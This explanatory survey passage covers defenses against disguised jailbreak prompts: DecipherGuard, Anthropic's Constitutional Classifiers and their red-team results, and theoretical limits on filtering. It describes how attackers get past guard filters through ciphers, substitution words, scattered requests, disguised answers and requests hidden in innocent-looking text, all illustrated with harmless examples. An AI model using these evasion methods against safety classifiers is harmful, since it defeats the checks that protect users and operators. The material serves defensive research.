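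All four models have open weights and between 7 and 70 billion parameters. The researchers tested cleaning combined with WildGuard on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, but they tested cleaning alone, cleaning with LlamaGuard-3 and varied wording only on Llama 3.1 8B. Results on one model do not reliably predict results on another even within this group. With no defense, character noise broke 62 requests on Gemma 2 9B and 95 on Llama 3.3 70B.

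## Filters that judge meaning instead of characters

When a disguise survives normalization, a filter can undo it and check the plain request, or be trained to recognize harmful requests while they are still disguised. DecipherGuard does both, while Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers rely on training.

### DecipherGuard

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *DecipherGuard*, developed a filter while working with the toll-road company Transurban on its customer-service chatbot. The filter puts a decoding step in front of LlamaGuard-3, which has 8 billion parameters. The decoding step works as follows:

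1. If the prompt is valid Base64, decode it.
2. Otherwise, detect the prompt's language. If it is Zulu, translate the prompt into English with Google Translate.
3. If it isn't Zulu, try the Caesar shifts and keep the result that the language detector recognizes as English.

LlamaGuard-3 then checks the result, so a Base64 "cGluZWFwcGxl" reaches it as "pineapple". The language detector supports 75 languages, but only Zulu triggers a translation. The steps stop at the first match, so Zulu text encoded in Base64 would reach LlamaGuard-3 in Zulu. A developer could fix that by repeating the steps until the text stops changing. The detector would probably classify an English prompt with a few Zulu words as English, so the prompt would go through untranslated.

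The researchers also trained LlamaGuard-3 to recognize jailbreaks, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method keeps the model's existing weights fixed and adds a small correction to them:

*W*new = *W* + *AB*

If *W* is an *h* × *h* matrix, then *A* is *h* × *r* and *B* is *r* × *h*. With *h* = 4,096 and *r* = 8, *W* has 16.8 million weights, while *A* and *B* together add only 65,536. Training adjusted about 4 million parameters in total, or 0.05% of the model, and took 58 minutes on two graphics cards.

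To test the filter, the researchers applied ten published attacks to 1,879 harmful requests. They used 940 of the resulting prompts for training and about 15,000 for testing. They didn't report false-alarm rates (FAR) separately, but combined them with the share of jailbreak prompts blocked (DSR) in one score:

OGP = √(DSR × (1 − FAR))

Solving this for FAR gives the last column of the table.

| Filter | Jailbreak prompts blocked | Harmless prompts blocked |
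|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 57.7% | about 0.1% |
| With decoding | 76.2% | about 0.1% |
| With LoRA training | 92.3% | about 0.9% |
| With both (DecipherGuard) | 94.1% | about 1.1% |

The paper's introduction gives 92.09% for the full system instead of 94.05%. A rate of 1.1% on the 2,000 harmless prompts, which were ordinary instructions, means about 22 wrongful blocks, compared with two or three for plain LlamaGuard-3.

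Decoding raised the original guard's detection rate by 18.6 points but the trained guard's by only 1.7. The trained guard could block most disguised prompts without decoding them. Three of the ten attacks used Base64, a Caesar cipher or Zulu. Even if the trained guard had blocked every prompt from the other seven, it would have had to block at least 74% of the prompts from these three to reach 92.3% overall.

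DecipherGuard may have learned to understand those prompts, or it may have learned to treat encoded and Zulu prompts as suspicious. The study can't distinguish these explanations, because every training example was a jailbreak labelled unsafe and the harmless test prompts were neither encoded nor in Zulu. If the second is right, DecipherGuard might block a Zulu speaker who asks a harmless question. Training on past-tense requests carried a similar risk of blocking history students' harmless questions.

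The next table shows how DecipherGuard handles the five kinds of disguise.

| Disguise | Decoding step | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| ASCII art | No effect | Not tested |
| Low-resource languages | Translates Zulu only | Blocks 76% of Zulu prompts after translation |
| Puzzles and substitution rules | Reverses Base64 and Caesar ciphers | Has to handle riddles and private rules by itself |
| Requests split across turns | No effect | Not tested |
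| Paraphrase | No effect | Not tested |

Paraphrase is probably a weak point. In July 2026 tests by Zhang and colleagues, LlamaGuard-3 stopped far fewer paraphrased requests than plain ones. None of the ten attacks used to train DecipherGuard was a simple paraphrase. Its 94% detection rate applies only to attacks it had seen in training, and the researchers leave other attacks to future work.

Decoding adds 38 milliseconds to the guard's 333, and nearly all of that added time is spent trying Caesar shifts. The reported 0.5 milliseconds for handling Zulu is a median over all prompts, most of which need no translation, so people writing in Zulu probably wait longer.

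### Training data written from rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) starts from a "constitution", a list of written rules describing what the classifiers should block and allow. The system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

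Language models then turn the rules into training data:

1. A model without refusal training writes questions about each category in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. A program creates variants of these texts by translating them, paraphrasing them, rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining these changes.
3. A model reads descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and writes new attacks, including long and multi-turn ones.
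4. The researchers add ordinary harmless questions from contractors, so that the classifiers also learn what normal use looks like.

Suppose the rules forbid instructions for peeling pineapples but allow the history of the pineapple trade. A model writes "How do I peel a pineapple?", which is labeled harmful because it came from a forbidden category. Because the plain question is written first, its Zulu, riddle and past-tense versions get the same label without anyone having to decode them. A normalizer has to recover the plain text from a disguised version, which is often impossible.

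Disguising a prompt can change its meaning. To check their test prompts for this, the researchers gave the disguised and plain versions to a model without refusal training and dropped any variant whose answer overlapped too little with the original's. A similar test has been proposed for judging whether paraphrases are equivalent.

Classifiers trained on more kinds of rewriting were generally more robust. The rules for allowed content reduce wrongful refusals. The paper doesn't list ASCII art among the rewritings, though it omits some details for security.

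### Separate checks on the prompt and the answer

The first version used two classifiers. The input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, without access to the prompt. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. The later part of its training uses the highest estimate so far,

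*p*ₜ = max σ(*z*ᵢ) over all tokens *i* ≤ *t*

where *z*ᵢ is the raw score at token *i* and σ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The maximum fits because the system can't resume an answer once it has stopped one. Checking each token lets users see an answer appear as usual, and lets the system cut it off partway. In one test, the output classifier stopped harmful answers too late in 117 of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts.

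The two classifiers cover different disguises. A request in Zulu or in verse may get past the input classifier, but the output classifier can still catch the answer if it is in plain language. If a prompt asks for the answer in code, the output classifier may fail to decode it, so Sharma and colleagues trained the input classifier to block prompts that set up coded communication.

### What the first red teams found

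Anthropic first tested a prototype by paying outside red teamers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions about a topic. Sharma and colleagues gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer all of them. The researchers estimate that 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours searching, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

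None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which makes it unusable in practice.

The best reports mainly used two strategies. One was harmless paraphrase, in which participants reworded a question until it sounded innocent and still got an answer that overlapped with the grader's list of expected facts. The other was to get very long answers, which matched more of the list because of their length. Sharma and colleagues think both strategies exploited the grading more than the classifiers, and that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

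They then built a more practical version of the filter for chemical weapons content. It reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%. The tests included 5,681 prompts with disguises absent from the training data, a harder test than DecipherGuard faced. But the researchers chose the blocking thresholds using their own set of jailbreak prompts, so the true rate may be somewhat higher than 4.4%.

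The new version raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. This increase was not statistically significant, though it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week. Anthropic reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to make the model answer eight questions. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies included ciphers and replacing harmful words with innocent ones, as in the word puzzles and substitution rules.

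The participants had advantages that a real attacker would lack. An automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week.

### Judging the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in the two-classifier design. An attacker can scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a long prompt and have the model put them together. An attacker can also have the model disguise its answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt.

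Suppose a long prompt that defines "umbrella" as a pineapple gets past the input classifier. The model answers, "Cut off both ends of the umbrella, then slice down the sides." The output classifier receives only this sentence, which doesn't mention fruit. A person who had read the prompt would know immediately that the answer is about cutting a pineapple.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, using the prompt as context. It stores its work on the prompt, so it doesn't reprocess the prompt for each batch. The exchange classifier needed no new kind of training because the existing input classifier also worked well in this role.

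The exchange classifier helps with scattered requests because the model eventually has to reassemble the pieces, often in a form that resembles the ciphers the classifier has learned to block. It helps with disguised answers because the prompt usually explains the disguise. But context isn't enough by itself. In tests by Huang and colleagues, a guard that saw the whole conversation still missed most answers in private codes. Their guard was an ordinary chatbot, while Anthropic had trained its classifier on disguised examples.

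The disguises also made the answers worse. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the output cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. These relative losses, called jailbreak taxes, were 34% and 56%, although Zhu and colleagues later found that the tax shrinks on stronger models.

### Lower costs from a two-stage system

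Running the exchange classifier took 50% more compute than running the two original classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues split the work into two stages. A small classifier checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't lead to a refusal. The small classifier passed on about 10% of traffic but used about 77% of the compute because it checked everything.

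The final system therefore replaces the small classifier with a linear probe, which uses activations that the chatbot has already computed. The probe estimates the probability of harm as

*p* = σ(*W*ᵀψ + *b*)

where ψ is the list of activations from all layers, and the researchers learn the weights *W* and the constant *b* from labelled exchanges. This resembles the harmfulness score that Aziz and colleagues calculated for different languages. For a model with 46 layers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

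Training the probe is difficult because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Two answers might both begin "Wash the fruit", and only one might go on to peel a pineapple. Ordinary training would push the score for their shared opening towards 50%, although the opening is harmless. The researchers instead give token *t* the weight

*w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(*z̄*ᵢ/τ)

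where *z̄*ₜ is the average raw score over the last 16 tokens and τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Tokens that the probe already considers harmless then have little effect on training. Averaging over 16 tokens also prevents a single odd token from causing an alarm.

If the probe's score is high enough, the system runs the larger classifier and combines the two scores, giving the probe 55% of the weight. The combination works better than either alone, partly because the two tend to make different mistakes. The probe also has an advantage over a separate weak guard, which has to work out a disguised request by itself. If the chatbot works out the request, its activations may reveal what it understood.

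The table compares four systems that Anthropic tested with red teamers. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks | Compute (two classifiers = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
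| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The one serious jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Because it did not answer all eight questions, Cunningham and colleagues say that nobody found a universal jailbreak. But elsewhere they define a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, and this one does.

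Its lower rate of serious jailbreaks could also be due to chance. If the final system were no better than the original pair of classifiers, a split at least as favorable as 1 serious jailbreak against 13 would still occur about 15% of the time, given the number of attempts on each. The evidence for the exchange approach as a whole is stronger. The three newer systems had 8 serious jailbreaks in 993,000 attempts, and a difference that large from the original pair would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which they aren't, and the guarded models and some of the questions also changed between tests.

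Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra compute, down from 23.7%. It also describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. That exaggerates the improvement, because the 0.38% came from a small sample and an earlier version of the system. In the newer comparison, the original design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the drop was about a third.

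### What these filters don't cover

The classifiers cover only the topics in their rules. The published rules for chemical weapons list phishing scams and fake IDs as examples that the classifier should not flag, so the model's refusal training has to handle them. Anthropic can write rules for another topic and generate new data, but it must then test the new classifier for wrongful refusals. A message can also look harmless, even together with its answer, and still be one step in a decomposed task. Detecting such a task requires a monitor that links conversations.

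Chemists and biologists can face a much higher rate of wrongful refusals than the 0.05% average. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them had the same refusal rate on general conversations.

A filter that sometimes fails can still prevent harm if the attacker needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project that requires *N* steps in a row. They assume that an attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a detailed answer and 50% of the time with a partial one. Based on their most successful red teamer, they assume that the guarded model gives detailed answers to 60% of steps and partial answers to the rest. The chance of completing one step is then

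0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

Over ten steps, the attacker's chance of success falls from 60% without the filter to 7% with it. The researchers present this only as an illustration, because the calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't recover from a mistake by asking again.

Outside experts found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system without the probe, but only with substantial effort. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has since reported automated attacks that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. Anthropic recommends combining the classifiers with other defenses, such as monitoring for users who trigger them repeatedly and retraining the classifiers when someone finds a new jailbreak.

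## What the cases share and where they differ

DecipherGuard and the Constitutional Classifiers both use a trained model instead of a normalizer's lookup table. All five kinds of disguise call for that change, but they differ in where they put the meaning of a request.

| Disguise | What carries the meaning | What would recover the request | What the disguise hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII art | The shape that symbols make across several rows | Reading the shape, or guessing the word from the sentence | Usually one word |
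| Low-resource language | The words and grammar of that language | A translator that covers the language | Everything, but only from readers who don't know the language |
| Word puzzle or substitution rule | A clue or rule in the prompt | Solving the clue or applying the rule | A few words, or the whole request |
| Request split across turns | How the messages relate to each other | All the messages, and a judgment about their purpose | The goal, though each message may be plain |
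| Paraphrase | The ordinary sense of different words | A judgment about what a full answer would provide | Often nothing |

A capable reader can turn an ASCII drawing, a Zulu sentence or a crossword clue back into "pineapple", which an ordinary word filter can then catch. Paraphrase and decomposition often leave no hidden string to recover. "How did cooks peel pineapples in the 1950s?" is already plain English, and so are the baker's questions about sponge, caramel and upturned cakes. A filter has to judge these requests by what the answers would enable.

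The disguises may also share a cause in the model. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), a taxonomy of jailbreaks, attributes the success of obfuscation to mismatched generalization, Wei and colleagues' idea that safety training covers less than pretraining does. This explanation fits drawings, rare languages and private codes, but it fits decomposition poorly, because a model should answer a harmless question like "How do I make caramel?" however good its safety training is.

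### The decoding argument

Let *N* be the normalizer, as before, and let *M*(*x*) be the request that the model understands prompt *x* to make. The argument that no normalizer can undo these disguises has four steps:

1. A normalizer merges two prompts only when its fixed rules turn both into the same string, as they do with a full-width "pineapple" and an ordinary one.
2. A disguise *d* gets a request *r* past the filter and still reaches the model when *M*(*d*(*r*)) = *M*(*r*) but *N*(*d*(*r*)) does not contain *N*(*r*). "Uphayinaphu" and "pineapple" mean the same to the model and remain different strings after cleaning.
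3. A program that undid every such disguise would have to give two prompts the same result whenever the model understands them to make the same request.
4. To do that for a prompt nobody has written before, the program must work out what the model would understand. It needs every language the model reads, every clue the model can solve and every rule a user might invent, so its ability to read prompts must come close to the model's own.

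The conclusion applies to a program that undoes every obfuscation, and an operator may not need one that does. Undoing an obfuscation also requires only some of a model's abilities. A translation model can recover "pineapple" from Zulu without being able to answer questions about fruit, and a probe on the chatbot's activations can use the chatbot's own interpretation of the prompt.

A filter can also detect obfuscation without reversing it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes filtering obfuscated prompts by counting characters per token. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, store common words whole, so ordinary English averages several characters per token, while Base64 and ciphered text tend to break into shorter pieces. The average doesn't reveal what the prompt means, so the operator must either block the prompt or pass it to a stronger check. Such a filter would probably also flag many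 harmless prompts in Zulu and miss harmful questions rephrased in the past tense, which are ordinary English.

Software that produces disguises has a similar limit. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that rewrites prompts in harmless ways to test whether a model's answers change. The tool has 68 rewritings in 11 families. Most are fixed functions, such as changing capitals or swapping in look-alike letters, with a median running time of about 24 microseconds. The tool calls a language model for paraphrases and round-trip translations because a fixed function can't produce them.

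A fixed function can change text in a way that no fixed function can reverse. A program that deletes the first letter of a word turns both "lime" and "time" into "ime", and only the rest of the sentence can show which word the user meant. This is why the normalizer of Zhang and colleagues merged none of the variants made with random character noise, even though a simple program had generated them.

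### Reversible transformations that the filter doesn't know

A user can invent a new rule for every conversation, so no list of decoders is ever complete. This problem lies behind the all-or-nothing limit that Glukhov and colleagues proved, which has a short formal version. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to *n* tokens long, and let *P* be the texts that the operator permits. A reversible transformation *g* turns each text in Σⁿ into a text in Σⁿ, and *g*⁻¹ turns it back. The theorem rests on three assumptions:

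- The model can apply any transformation that a user describes to its own answer.
- If the operator forbids a text *x*, it also forbids *g*(*x*) whenever the recipient knows *g*⁻¹. Encrypting a forbidden text doesn't make it acceptable for somebody who has the key.
- The filter checks the answer without knowing which transformations the user can reverse.

It follows that

*P* = ∅ or *P* = Σⁿ

so the operator must forbid every text or permit every text. To see why, suppose that the operator permits the sentence "Umbrellas keep off the rain" and forbids a guide to peeling pineapples. Some reversible transformation swaps these two texts and leaves all others alone. The user may have told the model to apply it, in which case the sentence about umbrellas is the pineapple guide in disguise, and by the second assumption the operator must forbid it. The same reasoning covers any other permitted text,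 so forbidding one text means forbidding them all.

The swap in this proof is useless to an attacker, because describing it requires already having the pineapple guide. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that attackers usually don't know the answer in advance and would need a rule that works on any text, such as encryption. But encrypted text looks random, and an operator could block random-looking answers with little effect on most users. A rule that hid the guide in natural sentences would be harder to block, but also harder for the model to follow without mistakes.

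The researchers also describe an attack that works when the operator permits only two answers. The user lets "yes" stand for 1 and "no" for 0, then asks for one bit of the forbidden answer in each conversation. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer takes 8,000 conversations, and the model has to compose the same answer each time. This is possible in principle, but it would leave a lot of evidence for a monitor that links conversations.

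The theorem concerns only the model's answers. For prompts, Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, which shows that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A prompt can contain a program or instructions that amount to one. Rice's theorem covers idealized computers with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real prompts of limited length. The researchers treat it as a sign of practical difficulty and point to virus detection, where defenders face the same problem.

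The theorem also doesn't cover several of the better defenses, including filters that read the model's activations and filters that check the prompt and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does. However, Glukhov and colleagues warn that Rice's theorem and decomposed requests would still cause trouble for a filter that checks the prompt and answer together.

The theorem rules out a guarantee that a permitted answer is harmless whatever the user knows, but it does not limit how often a filter succeeds. A filter that catches 95 disguised answers in 100 offers no such guarantee, so the strong results of the Constitutional Classifiers are compatible with the theorem. An operator could get a guarantee by allowing only prompts and answers from a pre-approved list, but the model would then be little more than a lookup table. Glukhov and colleagues prefer to treat filtering as a security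 problem and manage it with access controls and user monitoring.

### Prompt filters that run faster than the model

The July 2025 theorem by Ball and colleagues, whose proof hides a request in a time-lock puzzle, does concern prompts. A bare puzzle would look like a string of random digits, so the proof disguises it as ordinary writing. When a language model writes an innocent prompt, it picks each word partly at random, and if "pineapple" and "mango" are equally likely, the choice between them can carry one bit. The attacker's program uses the bits of a puzzle and an encrypted request to make these choices. The target model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle and decrypts the request. If time-lock puzzles are as hard to solve as cryptographers believe, a filter much faster than the target model can't tell such a prompt from an innocent one.

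Another of their theorems covers filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on, as a normalizer does if the model receives the cleaned copy. The hidden request survives if the filter makes only edits that would leave intact a watermark, which is a statistical signal in a model's choice of words. NFKC and case folding don't change the choice of words, so they would be unlikely to disturb such a signal, but a paraphraser might destroy it.

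Both results are about models built to recover hidden requests. Ball and colleagues argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money. Neither result covers a filter that can examine the model's internals.

### Sorting a published catalogue

These theorems don't show how many of the disguises in use a normalizer can undo. *SingGuard-NSFA*, a July 2026 report from Ant Group's AI Security Lab, catalogues attacks on AI agents and gives an example of each. Thirteen entries fall under encoding and structural obfuscation or multilingual obfuscation. The table sorts them by what it would take to undo the catalogue's example, and shows a harmless equivalent instead of the example itself.

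| Entry | Harmless equivalent | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenization disruption | p i n e a p p l e | An extra character rule |
| Unicode encoding | `\u0070\u0069\u006e\u0065` ("pine") | Known decoder |
| Base64 encoding | cGluZWFwcGxl | Known decoder |
| URL encoding | %70ineapple | Known decoder |
| Glyph transformation | bo luo (Chinese for "pineapple", in Latin letters) | Interpretation |
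| Structural embedding | Replace 7 with p: 7inea77le | Interpretation |
| Noise characters | pin4eapp2le | Interpretation |
| Low-resource language | Uphayinaphu | Interpretation |
| Mathematical reconstruction | Let *f* be a function that peels a pineapple. Derive *f*. | Nothing to undo |
| Formatting markup | `~~peel a pineapple~~` | Nothing to undo |
| Mixed languages | Ayúdame a peel este pineapple | Nothing to undo |
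| Translation chain | Translate into French, then do it: peel a pineapple | Nothing to undo |
| Language split | Explain how to peel a pineapple, one step in English and the next in French | Nothing to undo |

The five standard normalization steps undo none of the thirteen obfuscations. Adding a character rule that closes up spaced letters would undo one (8%). Decoders for public codes would undo three (23%), and four (31%) need interpretation. The Unicode entry is in the decoder group because its example spells out code numbers in ordinary ASCII, which NFKC does not change.

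The other five (38%) leave the telltale words readable, so a word filter catches them without normalization. They target other safeguards, such as a guard classifier trained mostly on English or a check on the model's answer. A filter that matches only words would also block harmless prompts, so the catalogue pairs each attack with a harmless message of similar form. For example, it pairs the Base64 attack with a request to decode a greeting, and the URL-encoded attack with a question about why web addresses write a space as %20.

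The share of entries that character rules can undo depends heavily on what the catalogue lists. It has no separate entries for look-alike, full-width or zero-width characters, and adding those three would raise the share from 1 in 13 to 4 in 16, or 25%. The catalogue also omits ASCII art, plain paraphrase and, by design, attacks that need several turns. Adding these three instead would lower the share to 1 in 16, or 6%.

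Other catalogues give other shares. *PIAtlas* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) classifies prompt injections by how they are constructed and divides obfuscation into eight techniques. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) lists ten ways to disguise text from an input scanner and records which the scanner detects. The scanner caught look-alike, zero-width and full-width characters directly, but it needed an extra decoding step for Base64 and URL encoding and a way to reassemble text split between fields.

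| Catalogue | Entries | Character rules | Known decoder | Interpretation | Nothing to undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SingGuard-NSFA* | 13 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Damianakis and Psounis | 8 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* | 10 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Character-level normalization undoes between 8% and 30% of the entries. The count of 1 for Damianakis and Psounis is generous, because their entry for character changes includes kinds of changes that a normalizer can't repair.

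Decoders add another 13% to 30%, but a user can nest one code inside another, such as URL encoding inside Base64. As with DecipherGuard, the operator has to repeat the decoders until the text stops changing, and *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* also recommends scanning the result at every level. The normalizer should also run after each decoding pass, because decoded text may contain full-width letters.

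### Why a count of methods isn't a share of successful attacks

Each entry in the table counts once, however often people use it and however well it works, so operators can't conclude from the counts that a normalizer stops between 8% and 30% of attacks.

Attackers use obfuscation at very different rates depending on the defense. Damianakis and Psounis labelled attack templates and found obfuscation in 5% of 4,663 from public benchmarks and 69% of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people tried to hijack a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defenses. Of thirteen real incidents that companies or researchers disclosed between 2024 and 2026, one involved obfuscation, or two counting a documented variant that used invisible characters. The attacks are prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, and the obfuscation class includes translation and rewording, so none of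 the three figures measures how many attacks a normalizer could have cleaned.

Frequent use of an obfuscation doesn't show that it works, either, since only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their goal. Obfuscation is also seldom used alone. Of 252 benchmark templates that used it, all but four combined it with another class of technique, such as a claim of authority or a fake system message. A normalizer that removed the obfuscation would leave the rest of the attack in place.

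A single entry can also cover variants that perform very differently. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) measures the spread as

VSM = (best rate − mean rate) / best rate

where VSM stands for variant sensitivity measure. If ASCII art in three fonts succeeded 10%, 20% and 60% of the time, the mean would be 30% and the VSM would be 0.5. A catalogue has one line for all three fonts.

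Methods overlap as well. The same paper defines union coverage as the share of test requests that at least one variant breaks,

UC = |⋃ *S*(*v*)| / |*P*|

where *S*(*v*) is the set of requests that variant *v* breaks and *P* here is the full set of test requests. The formula can cover different methods too. Suppose a researcher tests ten requests with look-alike letters, full-width letters and a Zulu translation, and a normalizer then removes the first two methods completely.

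| Requests that each method breaks | Coverage before cleaning | Coverage after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes 1–4, full-width 3–6, Zulu 1–6 | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Look-alikes 1–4, full-width 3–6, Zulu only 7 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In both rows the normalizer removes two of the three methods. In the upper row it protects no requests, because an attacker can still succeed on all of them by switching to Zulu, while in the lower row it protects six of the seven. To measure the normalizer's effect, a researcher would have to run all the methods on the same requests, with and without normalization, and let attackers switch methods when one stops working.

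Even then, the result would cover only the methods the researcher thought to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵⁰ different 50-token prompts, and nobody knows how many of them would work as attacks.
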